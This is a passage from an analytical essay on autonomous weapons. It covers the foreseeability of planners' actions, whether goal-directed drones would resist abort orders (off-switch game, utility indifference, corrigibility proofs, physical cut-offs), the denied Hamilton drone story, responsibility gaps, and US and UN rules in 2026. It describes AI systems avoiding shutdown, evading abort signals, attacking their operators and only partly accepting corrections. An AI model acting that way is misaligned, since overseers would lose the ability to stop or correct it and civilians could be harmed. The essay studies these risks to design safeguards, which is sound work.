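Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, defends a similar view against the philosopher Linda Eggert. Eggert objects that human control before a weapon is activated does not show that control is unnecessary afterwards. Schraagen replies that if a weapon departs from its users' intentions after launch, they failed to test it properly and should not have trusted it. This reply depends on the tests being reliable, and Schraagen explains in the same chapter why they can mislead. Most testing of self-driving cars, for example, took place in sunny California and Arizona. Similarly, a coalition commander may hear that an ally's system passed its tests, even though those tests did not resemble the battle at hand. Eggert's objection is therefore strongest when a weapon meets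 conditions that its testers never tried.

### What a person has to foresee

One possible standard is whether the person authorising an attack can list its targets beforehand. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores prediction at 0 if that person cannot see how the system will select targets, and at 1 if they can list every possible target. The paper requires more overall control when the target is more civilian. The drone with one road and one type of target would score fairly high, and the swarm sent to a province would score close to 0. But a list of targets leaves out many consequences, such as the harm people suffered from the roadblock, where no target was attacked.

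In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) offer a standard that can cover such harms. Their example is a civilian AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour, so checking each action would defeat its purpose. Instead, its user writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh and when it must call a person. The user then reviews what the agent has done and revises the agenda. This review can reveal harm that no single action shows. For example, the secretary might have a good reason for declining each meeting, yet over a week turn away mostly students who need supervision.

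When something goes wrong, Baum and colleagues ask whether the agenda protected what the user's role required it to protect and whether the user's reviews matched the risks, rather than whether the user foresaw the particular action. A commander's role includes protecting civilians, so an agenda that ignored their access to a hospital would be inadequate even if nobody had imagined the strikes on the bridge and the road. This standard is more realistic than expecting users to predict every move, though it demands more of them than listing targets.

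Revising the agenda is harder in war because a commander cannot undo a strike, whereas the secretary's user can correct the agenda after a bad week. Most of the revision would therefore have to happen in simulation. A system that loses its radio link also cannot call a person, so any condition for calling one needs a safe default, such as returning to base. Baum and colleagues warn that well-kept agendas and review records can create an illusion of control. They conclude that people should postpone using a high-risk system if current technology cannot meet their conditions for it.

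States have not settled the legal standard. Wood quotes a 2025 negotiating text under which a weapon's effects should be "adequately predictable" to those responsible for its use. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in early 2026 consultations complained that previously agreed language on predictability was missing, and one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that a review conference that November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it.

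### When planning outruns foresight

Giving a drone more freedom to plan makes its actions harder for its commander to predict. Tight limits make them easier to predict but remove much of the benefit of letting the drone plan.

The village formula can quantify this trade-off. With a civilian weight *w* of 20, following the launcher scored 58 points, based on a 60% chance of destroying it and a 2% chance of killing five people. If the five limits cut those chances to 35% and 0.1%, the score falls by 23 points to about 35, assuming the forecasts are right. But if the real chance of killing five people without the limits is above about 25%, the limited drone scores higher. With a weight of 100, it scores higher once that chance exceeds about 5%. Limits are therefore more useful to people who put a high value on civilian lives or have little trust in the drone's forecasts.

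Defenders of advance limits can reply that people don't need to predict each action if they control the range of possible outcomes. This works when the people setting the limits would accept even the worst outcome in that range, as on a stretch of sea where every vessel is an enemy warship. They must also be sure that the limits will hold. An area limit fails if the weapon miscalculates its position, and enemies can jam or falsify satellite navigation signals.

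Limits set before launch are not enough when they allow both acceptable and unacceptable outcomes and rely on the machine's judgement to avoid the unacceptable ones. For example, a drone allowed to fire at a launcher inside a village could hit the launcher cleanly or kill a family. The commander then has to trust the drone's forecast of the strike, or evidence from tests in very similar conditions.

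A commander can keep some of the benefit of planning by setting tight limits on force and looser ones on movement. The drone could work out for itself how to follow the launcher, stay hidden and save fuel, but fire only when the launcher is on the open road. Its movements would still need some limits, as the roadblock showed. If the launcher stayed among the houses, the drone could not find a new way to attack. It would return to base after 20 minutes, and the launcher might then fire on the town.

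## Whether a goal-directed machine would accept being stopped

A time limit or an abort order protects the villagers only if the drone obeys it. If the drone's planner predicts that an abort would end the mission before the drone reaches its goal, it gives higher scores to options that make an abort less likely, unless the goal function or the design removes the difference. The machine has a "reason" to avoid being stopped only in this sense, which requires neither a fear of death nor programming to protect itself.

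Suppose that following the launcher scores 58 points, as before, an aborted mission scores 0, and the drone estimates a 30% chance of an abort. Its average score is then 40.6. A route behind a ridge, where radio reception is poor, would cut the chance of an abort to 10% and raise the average to 52.2. The drone takes that route unless the detour itself lowers the average by more than 11.6 points, although its code contains nothing about escaping its commander.

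A goal-directed machine has an incentive to avoid being stopped only if its world model includes the possibility of a stop, a stopped mission scores lower than a completed one, and at least one of its options changes the chance of a stop.

Many writers on AI safety argue that almost any goal gives a machine an incentive to resist being stopped. The philosopher David Thorstad replies in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that a machine can have several goals, including respect for what people want. He gives the example of his dog, which prefers to eat what it finds in the street but, once told to drop it, prefers to drop it. A goal function could similarly give a high value to obeying an abort command. But someone has to include that value in the function, and the village formula counts only launchers and deaths.

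### Colonel Hamilton's drone

The best-known example of a machine resisting its operator is a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. According to the society's summary, he described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's final approval to strike. In this account, the operator sometimes refused, so the drone killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

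The story went viral, and on 2 June an Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). He still called it "a plausible outcome". He also said the thought experiment came from outside the military, but Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) contained no details of its origin.

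The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done or how often one would do it. It does show how a badly written goal could produce such behaviour, if the machine can predict how the operator will affect its score and can attack its own side. The part about the tower also illustrates a problem described in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). Penalising one way of blocking human correction leaves the incentive to block it in place, so the machine has a reason to look for ways the penalty does not cover.

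The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* asked how a drone that needed human approval could have attacked without it, and whether it could rewrite its own rules. If the drone could not bypass the approval requirement, killing the only person able to approve a strike would have gained it nothing. The story makes more sense if the operator had only a veto, so the drone could strike unless told not to. The article also asked why the designers had not made attacks on friendly forces impossible, and whether the drone had a separate kill switch.

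*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a less dramatic case, in which commanders recall an autonomous unit as a conflict calms down, but the unit carries on because the recall conflicts with its order to "defend at all costs". This too is a scenario, not a test, and a commander could avoid the problem by writing an order that allows for a recall.

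### The off-switch game

A machine can also have a reason to accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act without asking, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.8 and −20 with a probability of 0.2, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting alone yields

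0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

A perfect supervisor would allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring yields

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot gains 4 points by leaving its off switch working, because the supervisor knows something that it does not.

Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor blocks good actions and allows bad ones at the same rate *e*, deferring yields

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

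The robot does better to act alone once the supervisor's error rate *e* exceeds one third. If waiting loses *c* points, deferring yields 8 − 12*e* − *c*, and the threshold falls to (4 − *c*)/12. The loss is large when, for example, a launcher is about to disappear into the woods. With a loss of 2 points, the robot stops deferring when the supervisor is wrong more than one time in six. With a loss of 4, the robot gains nothing by waiting, even if the supervisor is never wrong.

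The threshold also falls as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring to a perfect supervisor | Error rate above which it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what its supervisor wants gains nothing by deferring. With a perfect supervisor, it scores 10 whether it defers or acts on its own, and it can expect to score less if it defers to anyone who might wrongly say no. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms this for a machine that has to work out a person's wishes from signals. If the person is imperfect, the machine leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those wishes.

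A machine is sometimes right to ignore its supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a machine makes the same calculation whether its certainty is justified or mistaken, so no one can judge from its confidence whether it should be allowed to overrule its supervisor.

The goal function in the TNO scheme is fixed, so a planner that uses it can be uncertain about the facts but not about what counts as a good result. If the commander aborts because the predicted number of deaths seems too high to justify the strike, the planner has no basis for treating this as a correction. It has a basis for deferring only if the commander may know a fact that is missing from its data.

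Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examine what happens when a machine and its human supervisor have different information. They assume that both want the same result and that asking carries no penalty. Under these assumptions, the machine never needs to defer if it knows everything the supervisor knows, and it can always defer if the supervisor knows everything the machine knows.

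An operator who sees only the drone's own video therefore gives it no factual reason to wait. A patrol near the house would change this by providing an independent source of information, which helps an officer judge a plan and also gives the machine a reason to accept the officer's decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or letting the person and the machine exchange a limited number of messages, can make the machine defer less often.

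### Removing the incentive, and losing the link

#### Uncertainty about the goal

"The Off-Switch Game" suggests building machines that are unsure of their goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an underconfident machine is ineffective, and becomes more so as its number of options grows. That is a drawback for a planning weapon, whose advantage is that it can consider many options. Soares and colleagues add that such a machine could still resist attempts to correct how it learns its goal. A drone that inferred the value of a civilian life from past commanders' choices might accept new examples of such choices, but have no reason to accept that they were the wrong thing to learn from.

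A failing radio link further weakens the incentive to defer. Suppose the supervisor is perfect, but a reply arrives with probability *r*, and the drone holds fire if none comes. Deferring then yields 8*r*, so acting alone scores higher when *r* is below one half. Designers can forbid the drone to strike without a reply, but then the protection comes from the rule rather than from the drone's uncertainty.

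#### Indifference to interruption

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, instead considers making a machine indifferent to being stopped. The usual method is to compensate it for a stop. In the village, the drone would receive 58 points for obeying an abort, the score it expected from continuing. It would gain by avoiding an abort if the compensation were 0, and by provoking one if it were 80, perhaps by flying so alarmingly that the commander called it back. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise in general. The right compensation also changes during the mission, because the expected score rises when the launcher nears open road.

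For machines that learn by trial and error, the response to being stopped also depends on the training method. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that some common methods produce machines that are indifferent to interruptions and others do not, although a simple change to the method sometimes fixes this.

Another approach is to train a machine to have no preference between missions of different lengths. Thorstad describes a small computer game in which an agent can collect more coins by making the game last longer. An ordinary agent makes the game last longer, but one trained for neutrality chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. A drone trained this way might be as likely to return early as to finish its task, which few commanders would accept.

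An indifferent drone also has no reason to keep its radio working. If a hill blocks the signal, the drone gains nothing by climbing to restore contact, because it scores the same whether or not an abort command can reach it. Soares and colleagues want a machine to repair a broken stop mechanism, or at least report it, but indifference alone gives the machine no reason to do either.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason not to rely on the goal function, proving that no single reward formula can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across a broad class of problems. The machine must obey a stop order, not prevent one, not provoke one, build only subsystems that also obey, and otherwise do its job. The proof does not show that any particular drone would resist being stopped, since a drone faces only some of those problems.

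#### Short horizons

A drone that plans only 30 seconds ahead gains nothing by preventing an abort that would come in ten minutes. Giving less weight to later results has a similar effect. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about machines that avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. The theorem applies only if the machine gives later rewards nearly full weight. Thorstad also rejects one of its assumptions, that we can learn nothing from training about how a machine will behave in unfamiliar situations.

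A short planning horizon does not help when the strike and the abort are both seconds away, and it leaves out civilian harm that comes later. A short horizon is also hard to keep once the link fails, because the drone then has to manage its own fuel and navigate home. If it plans only 30 seconds ahead, it may fly out of radio range without predicting that it will lose contact.

#### A cut-off the planner cannot reach

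A physical cut-off works whatever the planner calculates. For example, a separate circuit could disconnect the weapon release when it receives a coded signal, with no wire or software that would let the planner override it. Sahoo (2026) similarly argues in *The Controllability Trap* that limits on military AI agents should be enforced outside the part of the system that optimises.

Armstrong objects that a person with a finger on a detonator is not a sufficient safeguard, because a very intelligent machine could try to take control of the detonator or the person. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". These objections are serious for a machine that can outwit its designers, but much weaker for a drone that can only strike, follow or return. The cut-off should disable the weapon but leave the engines running, because an armed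 drone that lost power above a village would crash into the houses below.

Even a perfect shutdown circuit cannot act on a stop signal that never arrives, and a drone that flies behind a ridge is more likely to miss the signal. Designers can instead keep the weapon locked unless the drone has received a permission signal within the last minute. The drone then cannot strike if it loses contact for longer than that, which gives it a reason to stay in contact. But an enemy can then disarm it by jamming the link. A timer set before launch needs no link, but it cannot respond to a bus that pulls up beside the target.

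Sahoo proposes a compromise in which an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only reversible actions until it regains contact. This would forbid a missile strike, but perhaps not the roadblock at the bridge, since a parked vehicle can drive away.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behaviour. It also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and either could block a command to stop.

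Enemies can also forge stop orders. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that when language models could not verify a request, those that best obeyed genuine stop requests tended to be the easiest to stop with forged ones. A digital signature lets a weapon reject forgeries but does not help a genuine order get through jamming.

### Whether military planners have the scope

Soares and colleagues accept that it is easy to make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. They think the problem arises only when a machine has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider interfering with the button. Sahoo similarly notes that a drone following fixed waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction. For most current weapons, this is a good reply to the concern that a machine would resist being stopped. ARTUE could choose only from goals its designers had listed,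 and a drone whose world model contains no operator cannot predict what the operator will do. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) lists deliberately keeping a machine ignorant in this way as one method of preventing it from acting against human oversight.

A planner can learn to avoid being stopped if it trains in a simulator where operators sometimes abort missions. For example, if flights behind ridges are aborted less often, the planner can learn to favour those routes without any concept of an operator. It needs only a choice of routes and a score that drops when a mission ends early.

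It is weakest for language-model agents, whose training texts already describe operators and stop orders. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, leading language models usually stopped when told to, but Biyani and colleagues found none that did so in every setting. The tests used software tasks without weapons, so they do not show how often a military agent would fail to stop when ordered. Thorstad considers the evidence so far too limited to support strong claims about resistance in catastrophic situations.

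An agent that replans can also accept a correction without changing its behaviour much. In Sahoo's hypothetical scenario, a commander tells surveillance drones to disregard a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. Sahoo proposes dividing the change in behaviour by the change the commander intended, which gives 0.4 here. Only agents that score at least 0.6 for moderate corrections and 0.9 for large ones would be certified. This measure could reveal a partial response that a record of acknowledged orders would not show.

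Before a weapon enters service, testers could check whether its planner has an incentive to avoid being stopped. They could run the same mission in a simulator twice, once with aborts likely and once with aborts impossible, and compare the planner's choices. A drone that flies behind a ridge only when aborts are likely may be doing so to avoid an abort order. But a drone may also change its route for a sensible reason, such as staying closer to base when it expects a recall, so the testers would also have to check whether the new route made an abort order less likely to get through.

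## Responsibility for harm and the rules in force

Two philosophers argued in the 2000s that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the harm some machines cause, such as when an attack that nobody stops in time kills villagers. Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. People are normally responsible for a machine because they know roughly what it will do and can control it. Neither condition holds for a machine that keeps learning, because neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

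Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. In his example, an aircraft run by an advanced AI deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- The programmer may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people, in which case they accepted the risk. The programmer also did not make this choice. Sparrow compares programmers to parents whose children have grown up and left home.
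- The commander ordered the mission but did not pick the target. The more the machine decides for itself, the less fair it is to blame the person who sent it.
- The machine made the choice, but Sparrow thinks that holding it responsible requires being able to punish it, and nothing anyone does to it would make it suffer.

Sparrow believes that a just war requires somebody to be answerable for each death, as a minimal form of respect for the enemy. He therefore concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

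Sparrow accepts that careless programmers deserve blame, so the responsibility gap covers only the harm that remains when everyone has taken proper care. Such harm is common in ordinary life. A well-maintained brake can fail and kill a pedestrian, and few people conclude that driving is unethical. Sparrow's defenders can reply that a brake does not select its victim, but this difference supports his conclusion only if someone must be to blame for every death in war. Armies have long used shells that sometimes go astray, which suggests that they do not apply this standard.

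### What planning adds

Matthias's responsibility gap comes from learning, but a planner can surprise people without learning. For example, the planner that chose the three strikes on a bridge, a road and the launcher had the same goal function and search program as on the day of testing. After the strikes, three injured villagers died because no ambulance could reach them.

Each person involved had done something sensible. Legislators had set a weight on civilian deaths, engineers had written a program that finds effective combinations of actions, and the commander had ordered it to stop a launcher. Each strike passed the rule check. People died because the strikes cut the village off from its hospital, which nobody had decided to do.

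This differs from a recognition error. A commander who sends out a drone that mistakes one vehicle in twenty for a launcher knows what kind of mistake to expect and roughly how often, but there is no comparable error rate for harmful plans that nobody has thought of.

People build planners to find options nobody listed, so a commander can't foresee that one will crater a particular road. The commander can foresee, though, that a planner told to trap a vehicle may close routes that civilians need. Whether this leaves a gap in responsibility depends on how precisely a person must foresee the harm. In negligence cases, common-law courts usually ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. By that standard, somebody would still be to blame for many surprising plans, and the gap would cover only kinds of harm that careful people would not have considered.

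### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal law requires more than negligence. The Rome Statute of 1998, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would follow in the ordinary course of events, and most lawyers read this as excluding recklessness. Additional Protocol I uses "wilfully" for grave breaches such as attacking civilians. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. Under both treaties, however, the crime of causing excessive civilian harm requires knowledge that the harm will be excessive.

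Three deaths would probably not be excessive to stop a launcher about to fire on a town, so suppose thirty people die because the roads are closed. Suppose also that, in a separate incident, the drone fires on a family it has classified as the launcher's crew.

| The commander's state of mind | Closed roads, thirty deaths | Family attacked as "crew" |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: wanted this result | No | No |
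| Knowledge: was practically certain of it | Only if the commander saw that the whole plan cut off the hospital | No |
| Recklessness: knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Possibly, but this crime requires knowledge | Possibly, and enough under the Galić reading |
| Negligence: should have known | Probably, but not a war crime | Possibly, but not a war crime |

In the second incident, the case for recklessness depends on what the commander had read. If the drone misclassified civilians in 10 of 200 simulated missions, a commander who knew this accepted a risk of about 5% that it would make the same error in the attack. A commander who never opened the test report is harder to convict, although the danger to civilians is the same. Many legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a prosecutor has to prove that the commander suspected a problem and chose not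 to look. A defence lawyer would also argue that the commander had directed the attack at a launcher, not a family.

Under the Rome Statute's doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty if they should have known that their forces were committing crimes and did not act. The doctrine is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it presupposes a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone cannot have a guilty mind. Programmers are even harder to prosecute, unless they meant the weapon to kill civilians.

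Someone can still be held responsible when a prosecution for war crimes fails. The United States and Russia are not members of the International Criminal Court, but they can try their own soldiers, and American military law punishes negligent dereliction of duty. That charge would fit a commander who skipped the test report, though it would hardly reflect the seriousness of thirty deaths.

### Commanders, states and records

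#### Blame for the decision to deploy

The most direct reply to Sparrow is that commanders are responsible for deploying systems they do not understand. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash they did not choose, because they chose to drive. A commander who releases a planner without knowing how it behaves likewise risks other people's lives, and can't use that ignorance as an excuse.

This argument is convincing when the commander had a choice and knew how little anyone understood the system. It is much less convincing when a superior ordered the system's use, or when thorough tests had given good results. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior officer could close the gap by accepting responsibility for the machine in advance. The officer would then be certain to lose their career after a disaster, which would give them a reason to insist on better tests. But agreeing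 to take the blame does not make the officer deserve it, because people can agree to take the blame for events they cannot control.

#### States that pay without fault

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof focuses on the responsibility of states rather than individuals. In 2016 she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the laws of war without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposed holding states liable for "war torts", an idea borrowed from civil law, under which a company may have to compensate people it has injured even if none of its employees committed a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to lawful attacks, so that states would pay for the civilian harm they cause whether or not they broke the law.

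Existing law only partly addresses responsibility for such harm. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation where appropriate, but it applies only to violations. If every decision that led to the road closures was lawful, the villagers' families have no claim under Article 91.

Adding up the risk across missions supports placing liability on the state. Suppose a planner has a one-in-1,000 chance of making a catastrophic plan on each mission, and an air force flies it 5,000 times. Each commander takes a small risk that may be reasonable, but the government faces a more than 99% chance of at least one catastrophe and should expect about five. The government therefore knew that people would die, even though no individual commander did.

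The main difficulty with war torts is collecting the money. Foreign states usually have immunity in national courts, and governments may not admit what happened, as the unpublished investigation into the Minab school strike shows. A rich state might also treat compensation as a routine cost of war. Crootof intends war torts to supplement criminal trials rather than replace them, which answers the objection that payment lets guilty individuals escape.

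#### Responding to reasons, and tracing acts to a person

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, and a system that met both should leave no gap in responsibility. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts relevant to those reasons. Under the "tracing" condition, it must be possible to trace the system's actions back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and that others may justifiably blame them for its effects.

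The Harpy does badly on tracking because it dives on a radar even when its user would want to spare a school bus beside it. It does well on tracing because an officer who understood its simple mechanism decided to launch it. A good planner could do well on tracking, by holding fire for the bus, a crowd or a road that ambulances need, but badly on tracing if no single person understands how it works.

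Planning therefore tends to improve one condition and weaken the other. Engineers usually praise planners for responding to more of what people care about, while critics object that nobody can answer for what planners do, and both can be right about the same machine. The plan that closed the roads met neither condition. It did not respond to the village's need for a hospital, which the commander would have cared about, and nobody knew that the planner was likely to combine strikes in this way.

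The conditions are useful because they suggest remedies. An armed force could name one officer per system, have that officer study several hundred simulated missions, and forbid any launch that the officer has not approved. However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not specify how much understanding is enough, which a court would need to know. It is also not always clear whose reasons count when the commander wants the launcher destroyed regardless of the consequences and the legislators do not.

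#### Recording who accepted what

Arkin designed a "responsibility advisor" to accompany his ethical governor. Before a mission, it shows the operator what the machine may do and under which rules, and the operator must explicitly accept responsibility before the weapon can be used. It records each acceptance, so investigators don't have to rely on anyone's memory of it.

Such a record would make it harder for everyone involved to claim that somebody else had been in charge. It can't show that the operator understood the screen, because people often accept things they haven't read, such as long terms and conditions. Planning adds a further problem, because the operator accepts a mission before the machine has worked out its plan. After the deaths in the village, the record would show that the commander had authorised the mission and its damage limit. It would also show that nobody had accepted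 the closing of the last road, but not who should bear responsibility for it.

### Answering for an override

Elands and colleagues hope their goal function will also make blame clearer. They note that so many people and programs already contribute to a military operation that one person can hardly understand who caused what. Ethicists call this the "problem of many hands".

The scheme divides the work among separate groups. It also provides that anyone who goes against a plan that the machine has derived from the goal function will be "held accountable for disregarding the boundary conditions" that legislators or military authorities set, and may have to justify the decision to the courts.

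The rule makes sense when someone overrides the machine to use more force. Suppose the planner rejects a strike because of the people in the houses, and an officer fires anyway. The officer has replaced society's stated values with a personal judgement, and should explain why. But the rule as written applies equally to an officer who stops a strike.

Elands and colleagues allow a commander to abort if the system performs far below expectations or departs from its goal function. But an officer with a few seconds to decide rarely knows whether either has happened. An officer who sees a child run towards the launcher can't tell whether the planner failed to detect the child or included the child in its calculation and still selected the strike.

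The effect on behaviour could be large. Suppose an officer thinks that a proposed strike has a 30% chance of killing a family, and that the launcher, if spared, has a 50% chance of killing as many people in the town. If the officer approves the strike and the family dies, legislators, engineers and the commander share the blame, and the officer bears perhaps a fifth of it. But the officer bears all the blame for deaths in the town if they follow a veto.

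- Expected blame for approving: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06
- Expected blame for vetoing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

An officer who cared only about blame would approve the strike even if the family were certain to die, because 1 × 0.2 is less than 0.5. If the officer bore the same share either way, vetoing would bring less blame whenever the strike was more likely to kill than the launcher was, so the officer's interests would match those of the people at risk.

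The rule also fits poorly with the duty under Article 57 to cancel unlawful attacks. Elands and colleagues could answer that an accountable officer is not necessarily guilty, and that one who saw the child will easily satisfy a court. That is a fair point, but the prospect of a court case can deter even people who would win it. Fear of blame might also have the opposite effect, since the scheme is partly meant to relieve moral pressure that makes commanders over-cautious. No published experiment has tested which effect is larger.

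The researcher Madeleine Elish has described a related danger, the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over. TNO's rule could put the operator in this position by making them easy to blame, even when blaming them is unfair.

A better rule would require reasons in both directions, with stricter requirements for overrides that add force than for those that prevent it. Arkin's design similarly places heavier requirements on overrides that permit an attack the governor has blocked than on those that withhold fire. An inquiry should also examine vetoes, since a launcher left intact can still kill people, but it should not presume that the officer was wrong to depart from the machine's plan.

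### American rules in December 2026

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in its 2023 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that fit its users' intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and obey the laws of war.

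The directive does not specify how much judgement is "appropriate", and it may soon change. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on *The Washington Post*, describes a June memorandum in which President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The government had published no new version by late September and appears to have published none since, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

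Congress may turn parts of it into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put a set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the main requirements:

- Operators can supervise the system, intervene and end its operation, and a fail-safe gives them manual control.
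- The system sends them enough data to monitor it, and keeps records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- Testers check that it works in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt.
- A central repository collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Neither AI nor autonomy may be used for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft also refers to "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise it. The records and the repository would improve accountability more than that phrase. An armed force that has logged ten near misses with a planner can't easily claim that the eleventh was unforeseeable, and a commander who has read the log can't claim ignorance. Such evidence would strengthen a charge of recklessness and narrow the gap.

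There are also reasons for doubt. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funds by two-thirds. The committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from targeting nuclear weapons as well as from deciding to launch them. A committee draft is not binding unless Congress passes it and the president signs it.

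### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, its Group of Governmental Experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", a list of points that a future agreement might contain. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

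The chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the result at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirm that the laws of war apply. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance, call for measures to reduce risk, and deal with responsibility and accountability. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

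American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising an earlier draft, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which also relays reporting from *The Washington Post*. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", a reference to ethical considerations, and a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

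The March draft stated that people cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, a point that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed on behalf of the campaign for a ban. This is consistent with Sparrow's view that a machine cannot be held responsible, but the draft does not specify who should answer for harm when the programmer, the commander and the operator have all acted carefully.

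#### The November decision

The review conference in November had to decide what to do with these elements. A large group of states wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, but the text grew weaker through the last night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes from the viewpoint of an organisation that campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

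The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist. The conference therefore did not mandate negotiations on a binding treaty. The new mandate still goes a little further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement" but also a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

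| States | What they wanted in 2026 | Their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a binding protocol | The existing laws of war do not properly cover automated targeting |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, perhaps with some politically binding parts | More discussion alone would not match the urgency |
| France | A new mandate, possibly to negotiate | Some systems need prohibition and others regulation |
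| United States | Voluntary norms and more work on how existing law applies | Difficult legal and technical questions need more time |
| Russia | Further discussion, without new restrictions | Existing law applies in full, and each state should choose its own form of control |
| India | More time for structured deliberation | Rules should not stigmatise the technology or obstruct research |
| Turkey | A non-binding framework | The group's work should not become the basis for a treaty |
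| China | A mandate that every state can accept | The convention should keep developing rules for new technologies |

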